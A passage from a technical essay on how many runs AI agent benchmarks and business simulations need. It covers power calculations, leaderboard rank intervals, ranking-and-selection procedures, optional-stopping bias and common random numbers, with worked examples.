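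| Comparison | Reading of ± | Runs each | Cost of both agents' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Opus 5 | Standard deviation | 3 | $3,900 |
| Astra and Opus 5 | Standard error | 12 | $15,400 |
| Astra and GPT-6 Sol | Standard deviation | 20 | $18,300 |
| Astra and GPT-6 Sol | Standard error | 98 | $89,600 |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 | Standard deviation | about 750 | $720,000 |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 | Standard error | about 3,800 | $3.6 million |

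For the Grok comparison, the Opus 5.5 runs alone would cost $15,700 or $76,600.

A buyer can often choose between two agents without knowing which is better. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, or 93% of Astra's score, at about an eighth of the price per run. Because only the price difference is certain, a company choosing between the two for similar work might reasonably take GPT-6 Sol without spending $18,300 to find out whether Astra is really better.

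### Sixty thousand attempts at coding tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues applied the formula to coding agents in February 2026, with enough runs to measure the spread reasonably well. They used Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B further trained for coding), and the larger Devstral-2. They tested each model in two scaffolds, at temperature zero and at its developer's recommended temperature, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which took 60,000 attempts and 25.58 billion tokens.

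Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 at temperature zero in the simpler scaffold had the widest range, solving 60.6% of the tasks in one run and 66.6% in another. A single run could have produced either figure. The range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is better for planning.

When DeepSWE-preview ran the same task twice in the simpler scaffold, the two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero.

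One pair of Qwen3-32B runs shows how such a difference can decide the outcome. The task was to change how a component of the web framework Django steps through pages of results. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Ten runs per setting were enough to settle some comparisons. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points at each. Welch's interval for the difference is about 10 to 12 points. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero, and the interval for that change is roughly −1.0 to 1.6 points. Temperature may still affect Devstral-2 a little, but an effect of three points is very unlikely.

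For planning, Bjarnason and colleagues took the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their twelve configurations. These are the runs per agent for 80% power at the 5% level:

| True difference | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median spread, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. With 95% power, detecting a two-point difference takes 15 runs per agent. The entries of 1 hold only if the tester already knows the standard deviation from other runs, because it can't be estimated from one run per agent.

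These counts are low because each score averages 500 tasks. A typical top-ten agent on Vending-Bench 2 has a standard deviation of about 13% or 30% of its mean, depending on how the ± is read. Detecting a 10% difference between two such agents takes 29 runs each with the smaller standard deviation, or 143 with the larger. Devstral-2 solved nearly 64% of tasks at its recommended temperature, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A 10% difference from that score is about six points, which the two agents would need only one run each to detect, by the formula.

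### When the agent itself comes from a random process

In agent evolution, a program tries out changes to an agent's instructions, notes or scaffold and keeps those that score higher. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck affects comparisons between seven agent evolution methods. They made 1,030 independent evolution runs and tested the resulting agents in more than 2.1 million task attempts.

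Scores vary here for two reasons. Testing the same finished agent again gives a different score, with variance σ². Running the improvement method again gives a different agent, and the true quality of those agents has variance τ². If each finished agent takes the test M times, the number of evolution runs per method is

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²/M) / Δ²

The factor of 2 appears because the formula assumes that both methods have the same variances.

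Zeng and colleagues surveyed nine papers on agent evolution to find realistic values of Δ. Across 171 results, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one evolution run. The table shows how many runs each method needs when each finished agent is tested once.

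| Benchmark | Kind of task | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing spreadsheets | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | Answering questions from US Treasury bulletins | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text world | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 181 | 23 | 6 |

On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation comes from the test, so testing each finished agent many times would cut the number of evolution runs needed from 23 to about 3. On ALFWorld, the improvement method also produces agents of uneven quality, so even unlimited retesting would only cut the number from 19 to 9.

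The same distinction applies to business simulations. If a developer applies an improvement method once and then runs the resulting agent through twenty simulated years, those runs can measure precisely how good that agent is, but they give only one observation of the method.

### Skewed scores and missing bankruptcies

The formulas assume that sample means are roughly normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a normality test on their scores, and eleven of twelve configurations passed, though they note that the test has little power to detect departures from normality with ten runs. Each of their scores also adds up 500 separate results, which is a reason to expect the scores to be close to normal. There is no similar reason to expect this of the final balance of one business, especially when some runs end in bankruptcy and others compound their profits.

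The agent described earlier goes bankrupt in 20% of runs and has a true mean of $8,000 and a true standard deviation of about $4,200. A third of its five-run samples contain no bankruptcy, and in those samples the 95% interval excludes the true mean about 60% of the time. Across all five-run samples, the 95% interval contains the true mean only about 80% of the time.

Planning goes wrong for the same reason. A tester who has seen no bankruptcies will put the standard deviation of the surviving runs, roughly $1,500, into the sample-size formula instead of $4,200. Because the formula squares the standard deviation, it will then give about an eighth of the runs needed. More runs help because the distribution of the sample mean gets closer to normal and a bankruptcy is less likely to go unseen. With 20 runs, the chance of seeing no bankruptcy falls to about 1%.

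### A spread estimated from three to five runs

Even when scores are normally distributed, a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and 0.5 to 6.3 times with three.

The formula squares the spreads, which magnifies the uncertainty in them. Under the standard-error reading, it gave 12 runs each for Astra and Opus 5. Still assuming a true gap of $4,333, but allowing for the uncertainty in both spreads, the requirement could be anywhere from 5 to 56 runs, so 12 is only a rough guide to the scale of the experiment.

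*ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on operations research problems, reports standard deviations from three runs of one agent. It appropriately presents them as descriptions of those runs, not as confidence intervals. The largest was 6.5 percentage points, but with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 40 points.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to reuse the spread measured for a different agent. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) measured the spread of each unmodified agent's results from three runs. It then ran 15 modified versions once each and judged them by the spread of the corresponding original, assuming that the modifications did not change how much results vary. It checked this assumption by running some other modified versions three times.

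With three runs per agent, the usual test for equal variances rejects equality at the 5% level only if one agent's standard deviation is more than six times the other's. If the spread is estimated from three runs alone, a single run must differ from their average by about five standard deviations to count as significant. Pooling estimates of the spread from several agents would lower that threshold, but only if the agents vary by similar amounts, and GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not in AhaBench.

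### Bootstrapping a handful of runs

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. It draws many new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and measures how much the mean varies across them. It works well with many runs, but five runs allow only 126 distinct samples, and three runs allow only ten.

Bootstrap intervals from so few runs are too narrow. With five runs, the spread of the resampled means is on average about 11% smaller than the usual standard error. The simplest bootstrap interval also doesn't use the larger multiplier that the t formula applies to small samples, so it ends up a little over 60% as wide as the t interval. Resampling also cannot produce an outcome that never occurred, so if none of the five runs went bankrupt, none of the resampled runs will either.

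*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used the bootstrap to estimate how much scores vary when the same model repeats the same tasks. For a Gemini model on 25 tasks, the average estimate was 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 6. With 150 tasks, the average was 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.6. At the low end of the 25-task interval, reruns would always agree and one run would be enough. At the high end, each agent's scores would have a standard deviation of 6 points, and detecting a two-point difference would take 142 runs per agent.

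## How many runs does a whole leaderboard need, and how should they be shared out?

A leaderboard of 15 agents involves 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 pairwise comparisons, and its order is right only if all of them are right. Adding agents also tends to shrink the gaps between neighbours, because more scores fall within the same range. Halving a gap quadruples the runs needed to detect it, so a complete ranking can require far more runs than anyone will pay for. Finding out which agents are clearly better than which others, or picking the best one, takes far fewer runs.

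### Many comparisons at once

If 15 agents are equally good and a reader tests every pair at the 5% level, about five of the 105 gaps will look significant by chance, and about 82% of such leaderboards will contain at least one such gap. A reader who tests only the most striking gap has the same problem, because they chose it by looking at all the gaps.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 105 comparisons, a gap must exceed 3.49 standard errors instead of 1.96, which keeps the chance of one or more false differences in the whole table to at most 5%. In the sample-size formula for two agents, the first factor rises from 7.84 to 18.7, so each comparison needs 2.4 times as many runs. If only one agent, chosen in advance, is compared with the 14 others, each comparison needs 1.8 times as many runs as a single comparison would.

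### Fifteen models, ten runs each

Most business simulations run each model three to five times. *Business Arena*, published in August 2026, ran each of 15 models ten times. The agent starts with $80,000 and runs a cross-border wholesale shop for 30 simulated days. It buys from suppliers based on real Alibaba.com listings, pays freight and tariffs, applies for permits and competes with 60 scripted sellers. The score is final net worth, with unsold stock counted at 85% of its cost. All 150 runs used the same world seed.

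Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean net worth, $188,488, about nine times the $20,856 of last-placed MiniMax M2.5. About half of the runs lost money, and only four models, not including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept their starting capital in all ten runs. The best strategy that human experts programmed for the same world earned $436,195.

To check the ranking, *Business Arena* randomly split each model's ten runs into two sets of five, ranked the models on each set, and repeated this 50,000 times. The mean Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.898, where 1 means they agree exactly and about 0 means they are unrelated. The same three models took the top three places in both sets in 98.7% of the splits.

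These results are good evidence that the models differ and that the top three are ahead of the rest in this world, but much weaker evidence about exact places. With 15 agents, a correlation of 0.898 means a typical agent moved about two places between the halves. The top three were stable because third place was $38,000 above fourth. Within the top three, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by $19,600, with a standard error of $25,800. The analysis also recorded whether the two halves agreed on the leader, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. If averages of five runs are roughly normal, the published means and spreads imply that the halves agreed in a little under half of the splits.

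The paper also reports an *intraclass correlation*, here the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. It was 0.626 for single runs, 0.893 for averages of five and 0.944 for averages of ten. By the same formula, averages of three would reach 0.83. These figures depend on which models are in the table, and a few very weak ones raise them. For the top three models alone, the estimate is zero, because their means differ by less than chance would typically produce with runs this variable.

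Because the runs share a seed, they don't show whether the ranking would hold in another world, which the paper calls a separate question. In eight of the ten worlds used to test scripted strategies, a program that responded to market incidents beat one that ignored them, so a test in a single world could have missed the difference.

### Rank intervals and tiers

A *rank interval* is the range of places that one of the 15 agents could hold, given the data. Its best place is one more than the number of agents that are clearly better, and its worst is 15 minus the number that are clearly worse. The intervals in the table come from Welch's tests on every pair of models in Business Arena, using the published means and standard deviations. The Bonferroni correction gives about 95% confidence that all 15 intervals are correct at once.

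| Agent | Mean | Standard deviation | Places, each pair tested at 5% | Places, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 1–3 | 1–9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 1–3 | 1–9 |
| Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 1–3 | 1–7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | $28,321 | 4–7 | 1–9 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 4–9 | 1–9 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | 4–9 | 1–14 |
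| Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 5–9 | 2–14 |
| Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | $31,759 | 5–9 | 2–14 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | 4–11 | 1–15 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | $30,921 | 9–14 | 6–15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | $27,568 | 9–14 | 6–15 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | $31,145 | 10–15 | 6–15 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | $35,218 | 10–15 | 6–15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $46,130 | 10–15 | 6–15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 12–15 | 9–15 |

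The uncorrected tests separate 74 of the 105 pairs of models, and the corrected tests separate 35. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the only neighbours in the table that the uncorrected tests separate. After correction, Qwen 3.8 Max could hold any rank. Fable 5 has a narrower interval than the two models above it because its runs varied less.

More runs would not easily fix this. The median gap between neighbours is about $5,000, and the typical standard deviation is about $38,800. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take more than 900 runs of each model, even without a correction.

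A *tier* is a group of agents that the data cannot separate. The uncorrected intervals suggest three rough tiers here: the top three, the next six and the last six. The boundaries are not sharp, since the tests separate Gemini 3.5 Flash from Opus 4.6 but can't separate either from GPT-5.5. Two agents in the same tier may still differ by an amount that matters to a buyer.

A tester who cares mainly about the top can use Gupta's subset selection, one of several methods that Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, explain for simulation users. It keeps every agent whose mean is within

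h × σ × √(2/n)

of the highest mean. Here σ is the standard deviation of single runs, n is the number of runs per agent, and h is a constant that grows with the number of agents. For 15 agents and 95% confidence, h is about 2.55. With the typical spread in Business Arena, the margin is $44,300, and the method keeps exactly the top three. The group then contains the truly best agent with 95% probability.

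That version assumes that all the agents vary equally, which is false here. A version that allows unequal spreads keeps the top three models plus Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 drops out even though its mean is higher than Kimi K3's. Its scores varied so little that ten runs are enough to show it is worse than Fable 5, whereas Kimi K3's true mean could still be much higher than its average so far.

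*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found tiers among nine agents that tried to work out the equations behind 80 simulated scientific systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven agents solved between 17 and 24, and no two of them differed significantly. Astra solved 12 systems that Fable did not, and Fable solved two that Astra did not. Two equal agents would differ by at least this much with a probability of 0.013 (the p-value). That is convincing if the comparison was planned in advance, but correcting for all 36 pairs of agents would require a p-value below 0.0014.

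### Three rounds of Accelerate Bench

Repeating a whole leaderboard is the most direct way to see how stable it is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave coding agents 32 scientific programs to speed up and scored the average share of running time they saved. On the first version of the benchmark, eight agents attempted every task three times. These are their scores in each round, in percent:

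| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| Hy3 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 |

The agents in first, second and last place were the same in every round. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash swapped third and fourth place, and three other agents traded fifth, sixth and seventh. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order. Some of this stability was luck, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept second place in round 1 by a third of a point.

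An agent's score on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points between rounds on average, but its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points, because much of the variation cancels across the 32 tasks.

Liu and colleagues then tested 16 agents on a revised version, mostly with one run per task. They resampled the 32 tasks to see which score differences could be due to the choice of tasks. This separated 64 of the 120 pairs of agents, but no pair with adjacent ranks below the top two. Resampling tasks does not account for variation between runs, and the scores of two agents that were run repeatedly had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. They therefore warn against ranking agents that are a few points apart in single runs.

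### Planning to find the best

Simulation analysts often need only to identify the best of several factory layouts or stock policies. *Ranking and selection* procedures determine how many runs each option needs for that choice. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, started from the experimenter's desired probability of a correct ranking, instead of testing whether all the means are equal.

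No fixed number of runs can guarantee finding the best agent if the runner-up may be arbitrarily close. Bechhofer's solution is the *indifference zone*. The experimenter chooses δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and the procedure picks the best agent with a stated probability whenever its lead is at least δ. Each agent needs

n = 2 × h² × σ² / δ²

runs, rounded up, and the experimenter selects the agent with the highest mean. The constant h is the same as in Gupta's method. For 95% probability it is about 1.64 with two agents, 2.06 with four and 2.55 with fifteen. If the lead is smaller than δ, the selected agent is still within δ of the best with 95% probability.

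For Business Arena, with δ = $20,000 and the typical spread, the formula gives 49 runs per model, or 735 in all. The actual ten runs per model would meet the 95% standard only for a lead of at least $44,000.

Bechhofer's formula requires a known standard deviation, which experimenters rarely have. Rinott's two-stage rule of 1978 estimates it first. Every agent makes n₀ initial runs, which give a standard deviation Sᵢ for agent i. The agent's total number of runs is then (h × Sᵢ / δ)², rounded up, or n₀ if that is larger. Agents with more variable scores therefore get more runs. Rinott's h is larger than Bechhofer's because it allows for error in the estimated standard deviations. After all the runs, the rule selects the agent with the highest overall mean.

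Both rules allow enough runs for the hardest case, in which every rival is exactly δ behind the best. If most rivals are much further behind, many of those runs are wasted. In 2001 Kim and Nelson published a sequential procedure that drops agents as soon as they are clearly inferior.

### Four agents, eliminated one at a time

Suppose four agents have true means of $15,000 (A), $13,000 (B), $10,000 (C) and $6,000 (D), and each agent's runs have a standard deviation of $4,000. The tester knows none of this but wants a 95% chance of choosing the best agent if its true mean is at least δ = $2,000 above the next best. Goldsman and colleagues describe Kim and Nelson's procedure as follows.

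Every agent first makes n₀ runs, here ten. With k agents and a permitted error rate of α, the tester calculates

η = ½ × [(2α / (k − 1))^(−2 / (n₀ − 1)) − 1]

h² = 2 × η × (n₀ − 1)

For four agents and α = 5%, η is 0.565 and h² is 10.16. The tester also estimates S², the variance of the difference between two agents' runs. For independent runs with these spreads, S² is about 2 × 4,000², or 32 million.

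After r runs each, the procedure drops any agent whose mean is more than W(r) below another's, where

W(r) = (δ / 2r) × (h² × S² / δ² − r)

or zero if this is negative. In the example, W(r) is $1,000 × (81.3/r − 1). The margin is wide at first and narrows with each run. If the running averages stay at the true means, the procedure goes like this:

| Runs each | Margin W(r) | Result |
|---|---|---|
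| 10 | $7,100 | D is $9,000 behind A and drops out |
| 14 | $4,800 | C is $5,000 behind A and drops out |
| 28 | $1,900 | B is $2,000 behind A and drops out |

The sequential procedure takes 10 + 14 + 28 + 28 = 80 runs in total. Equal allocation by Bechhofer's formula takes 2 × 2.062² × 4,000² / 2,000², which rounds up to 35 runs each, or 140 in all. The sequential procedure therefore saves 60 runs, even though Bechhofer's formula has the advantage of a known standard deviation.

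In practice the running averages fluctuate, so the total number of runs varies from one experiment to the next. The saving also depends on the gaps between agents. If A and B were equally good, the procedure could continue until each had made 82 runs, for a total of about 188.

### A fixed budget

Many testers know what they can spend but not what probability of success it will buy. Chen, Lin, Yücesan and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*, address this with *optimal computing budget allocation*, which divides a fixed number of runs to make a correct choice as likely as possible. Each agent other than the leader gets runs in proportion to

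(σᵢ / Δᵢ)²

where σᵢ is its standard deviation and Δᵢ is how far it is behind the leader. Close rivals and erratic ones therefore get the most. The leader's share is σ_b × √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²), where σ_b is the leader's own standard deviation and the sum covers the runs Nᵢ given to the others.

With 80 runs for the same four agents, A and B get 36 each, C gets 6 and D gets 2. The chance of choosing the wrong agent is then about 2%, compared with about 6% if each agent gets 20 runs.

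The true means and spreads are unknown, so the tester makes a few runs of every agent, calculates the shares from those results, and updates them as more runs come in. An agent whose first runs are unusually unlucky can end up with too few later runs to correct its estimated score. The method also doesn't guarantee a probability of success, unlike the procedures of Bechhofer, Rinott, and Kim and Nelson.

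All these savings come from giving fewer runs to agents that are unlikely to be best. That suits a company choosing one agent, but it leaves the order of a leaderboard's lower half uncertain. *Approximate Simulation Budget Allocation for Subset Ranking* adapts the budget method to rank a chosen group of competitors, which is closer to what a leaderboard does.

Goldsman and colleagues report that the procedures tolerate moderate departures from a normal distribution but perform badly if an agent's observations depend on one another. Separate runs are independent. Simulation studies usually handle skewed results by averaging observations in large batches, which is impractical when one run costs hundreds of dollars. Rules that estimate the spread from the first ten runs are particularly at risk of missing bankruptcies, since an agent that fails 20% of the time has an 11% chance of surviving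 all ten.

### More tasks or more repeats?

When a benchmark is made of separate tasks, the tester can also choose whether to use the same budget to attempt many tasks once or fewer tasks repeatedly. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied this choice using 165 questions from GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and 50 from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. Most agents attempted every question 64 times.

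They report an intraclass correlation, but it compares questions for one agent, whereas the one in Business Arena compares agents:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between questions, which differ in difficulty, and σ_w² is the variance between repeated attempts at the same question. A value near 1 means the agent reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. On GAIA's three levels, GPT-4o with web search had values of 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30, and GPT-5 had 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63. On FRAMES, eight agents ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

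Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign of a more consistent agent, and conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions. But their variances suggest that GPT-5 was less consistent between attempts, with a σ_w² of about 0.09 compared with about 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results hardly varied because it answered only 6.6% of those questions correctly. GPT-5's value is higher because it solved some questions and not others, which greatly increased σ_b².

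The study also found that the estimated ICC settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the two easier GAIA levels and after 32 or more on the hardest. These counts are for measuring the ICC, not for telling two agents apart. They are also partly due to the study estimating σ_b² from the variance of the questions' average scores. That variance includes noise from individual attempts, so estimates from few attempts are too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimated ICC fell from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.30 with 64. Subtracting the noise, as Business Arena does, gives 0.28 to 0.30 with eight or more attempts.

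The study's advice on budgets is sound. With n questions and T attempts at each, the variance of an agent's average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

For a fixed total of nT attempts, the second term stays the same and only more questions can reduce the first. In the study's example, where σ_b² is five times σ_w², spreading 400 attempts over 100 questions gives a standard error 68% smaller than spreading them over ten. Repeats are the better use of money only when there are no more questions to add. This assumes that the questions represent a wider class of tasks. If only those particular questions matter, σ_b² is irrelevant and repeats still reduce the error.

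A single-world simulation is a benchmark with n = 1. Its variance as a measure of general ability is σ_b² + σ_w²/T, where σ_b² is now the variance in the agent's expected score between worlds. Repeating runs in the same world doesn't reduce σ_b², and σ_b² can't be estimated from one world.

Testers often can't add tasks to such a benchmark. The twelve months of a simulated year can't be counted as twelve separate tasks, because each month begins with the stock, cash and reputation left from the previous one. A new scenario needs its own suppliers, customers, prices and calibration, and every agent must then play it in full. If the simulator accepts a new world seed, the tester can easily vary demand and delays, but the rules and the market stay the same.

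Benchmarks that generate their worlds automatically avoid much of this problem. Ji and colleagues had a program write all 80 systems, and the number of systems solved changed little when they repeated the test. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved 18, 18 and 16 systems in three passes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 17, 16 and 15, although about one system in eight had a different outcome in a later pass. These investigations are much smaller than a simulated year of business, so the study could run 80 of them per agent.

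### Adding runs until a gap appears

Testers often look at the first few results and then decide whether to run more. This is harmless if they decide only from how much each agent's scores vary between runs, but not if they stop once the gap between agents looks convincing. Suppose two agents are equally good. A tester makes five runs of each and tests the difference at the 5% level. If it is not significant, the tester adds five more runs of each and tests again. The chance of finding a false difference is about 14% with up to five tests and about 19% with up to ten. A tester who could keep adding runs forever would eventually find one. Estimates of real differences also come out too large, because testers are more likely to stop when luck has widened the gap.

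Rinott's rule uses the initial runs only to estimate how much each agent's scores vary. It then sets each agent's total number of runs before anyone compares the means, so a chance gap between them can't end the experiment early.

Kim and Nelson's procedure compares the means after every run, but it requires much stronger evidence at the start. In the example with four agents, a gap of $3,500 after ten runs each would be significant in an ordinary 5% test, but the procedure drops an agent only if it is more than $7,100 behind. These margins limit the chance of dropping the best agent at any point to 5%. The guarantee holds only if the tester sets δ, α and the number of initial runs in advance and then follows the rule.

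A simpler plan is to schedule a few checks of the results in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. With five equally spaced checks comparing two agents, requiring a gap of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Selective reruns cause a similar bias even when no one runs a significance test. If a developer repeats a run only when its new model scores badly, and publishes the better result, the model's average will be too high. Keeping all the runs in the average reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because an unlucky first run gets averaged with a rerun and a lucky one doesn't.

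## Can every agent be given the same luck?

The calculations so far have assumed that the agents' runs are independent, so a gap between two agents may partly reflect an easier year for one of them. A tester can remove some of that luck by giving both agents the same world seed. Both agents then face the same slow March and the same late deliveries, and any effect those events have on both scores cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Simulation analysts call this method *common random numbers*. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) describes it as probably the most popular way to make simulated comparisons more efficient.

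### Where the saving comes from

Suppose two agents each run once in the same five worlds. (The figures are invented.)

| World seed | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Mean | $6,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

Both agents' scores have a standard deviation of about $3,000. Welch's interval for A's advantage, which ignores the seeds, runs from −$3,400 to $5,400. But the five differences between the agents' scores on the same seed have a standard deviation of only about $700. A t-interval for their mean runs from about $100 to $1,900, so A is ahead.

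The general formula follows from squaring a difference. If the two scores in one world deviate from their means by d₁ and d₂, their difference deviates by d₁ − d₂, and the square of that is d₁² + d₂² − 2d₁d₂. The averages of the first two terms are the agents' variances. The average of d₁d₂ is their covariance, which equals ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores across worlds. With n worlds, the variance of the difference between the means is

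(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

Independent runs have ρ = 0. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs per agent becomes

n = 7.84 × (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / Δ²

If both agents have the same standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the number of runs needed, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 90%.

The saving is smaller when one agent's scores vary much more than the other's, because the smaller swings can only partly cancel the larger ones. In AhaBench, GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 have standard deviations of about $360 and $1,620, so even perfectly correlated scores would save only 42% of the runs.

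Pairing can also widen the confidence interval when there are few runs, because it leaves fewer degrees of freedom. Five pairs give 4 degrees of freedom and a critical t value of 2.78, while two independent sets of five give about 8 and a value of 2.31. If the spreads are equal, the correlation between paired scores must exceed about 0.31 before the paired interval tends to be narrower. With three runs per agent, as in several of these benchmarks, it must exceed about 0.58.

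*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured such correlations in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learning program sets government policy. It compared policies with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds. Correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the goal and the outcome. In one comparison, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval, which then ran from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018. Matching the paired precision would take about 21 times as many independent runs.

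The seed in that simulator fixes everything random, including the learning process that produces each policy. Sharma suggests that each seed led to much the same tax regime with or without the basic income, which would explain the high correlations. A world seed controls much less of what happens to a language-model agent.

### When shared luck backfires

Common random numbers help only if the same luck tends to move both scores in the same direction. Glasserman and Yao prove that this happens in a class of systems where no event cancels another that is already under way, and where changing the order of events doesn't change which events can happen next. A single queue that serves customers in order of arrival is one example. In practice, they advise checking what happens when events change order.

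Business simulations can easily violate these conditions. Bankruptcy cancels all pending deliveries, and whether a delivery arrives the day before the cash runs out or the day after can decide whether the business survives. Sharing seeds may still help, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

The correlation can even be negative. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, with occasional surges in demand. A surge can benefit an agent with spare server capacity, but it may overload the servers of an agent without it, whose unhappy customers then cancel and damage its reputation. If surges were the main source of luck, the first agent would tend to do well in the worlds where the second did badly.

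In *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, Wright and Ramsay (1979) found that using the same random numbers for different stock policies in a typical inventory model produced negatively correlated results, which increased the variance of the difference between policies. If two agents' scores have equal variance and a correlation of −0.3, comparing them on shared seeds takes 30% more runs than on independent seeds for the same precision. A paired confidence interval remains valid because it uses the observed differences, but Welch's interval would be too narrow because it ignores the correlation.

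*Antithetic variates*, another way to reduce variance, pairs each run with one that uses mirrored random numbers, so good luck in one becomes bad luck in the other. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* reports that combining it with common random numbers can create unwanted negative correlations, and recommends pilot runs of both systems to decide which method to use. A pilot of a few expensive runs gives only a rough answer. If five seeds show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation is about −0.7 to 0.96.

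### Keeping the draws in step

The same seed doesn't guarantee the same luck. A random-number generator produces a fixed list of numbers for each seed, and a simple simulator takes the next number on the list whenever it needs one. Suppose the list begins 0.12, 0.85, 0.40, and the simulator uses 0.12 for Monday's demand. Agent A does nothing else that day, so Tuesday's demand uses 0.85. Agent B emails a supplier on Monday, and the simulator uses 0.85 to decide how long the reply takes. B's Tuesday demand then uses 0.40, and every later draw is shifted too. *Synchronisation* means arranging the draws so that each random number has the same purpose in every run.

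CEO-Bench gives each component of the simulator its own random number generator. With the same seed, an agent that pays for market research several times discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever it has done elsewhere in the business. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses a similar design for a much shorter test. It uses one master seed to derive separate seeds for the choice of requests, their wording and each round of model calls.

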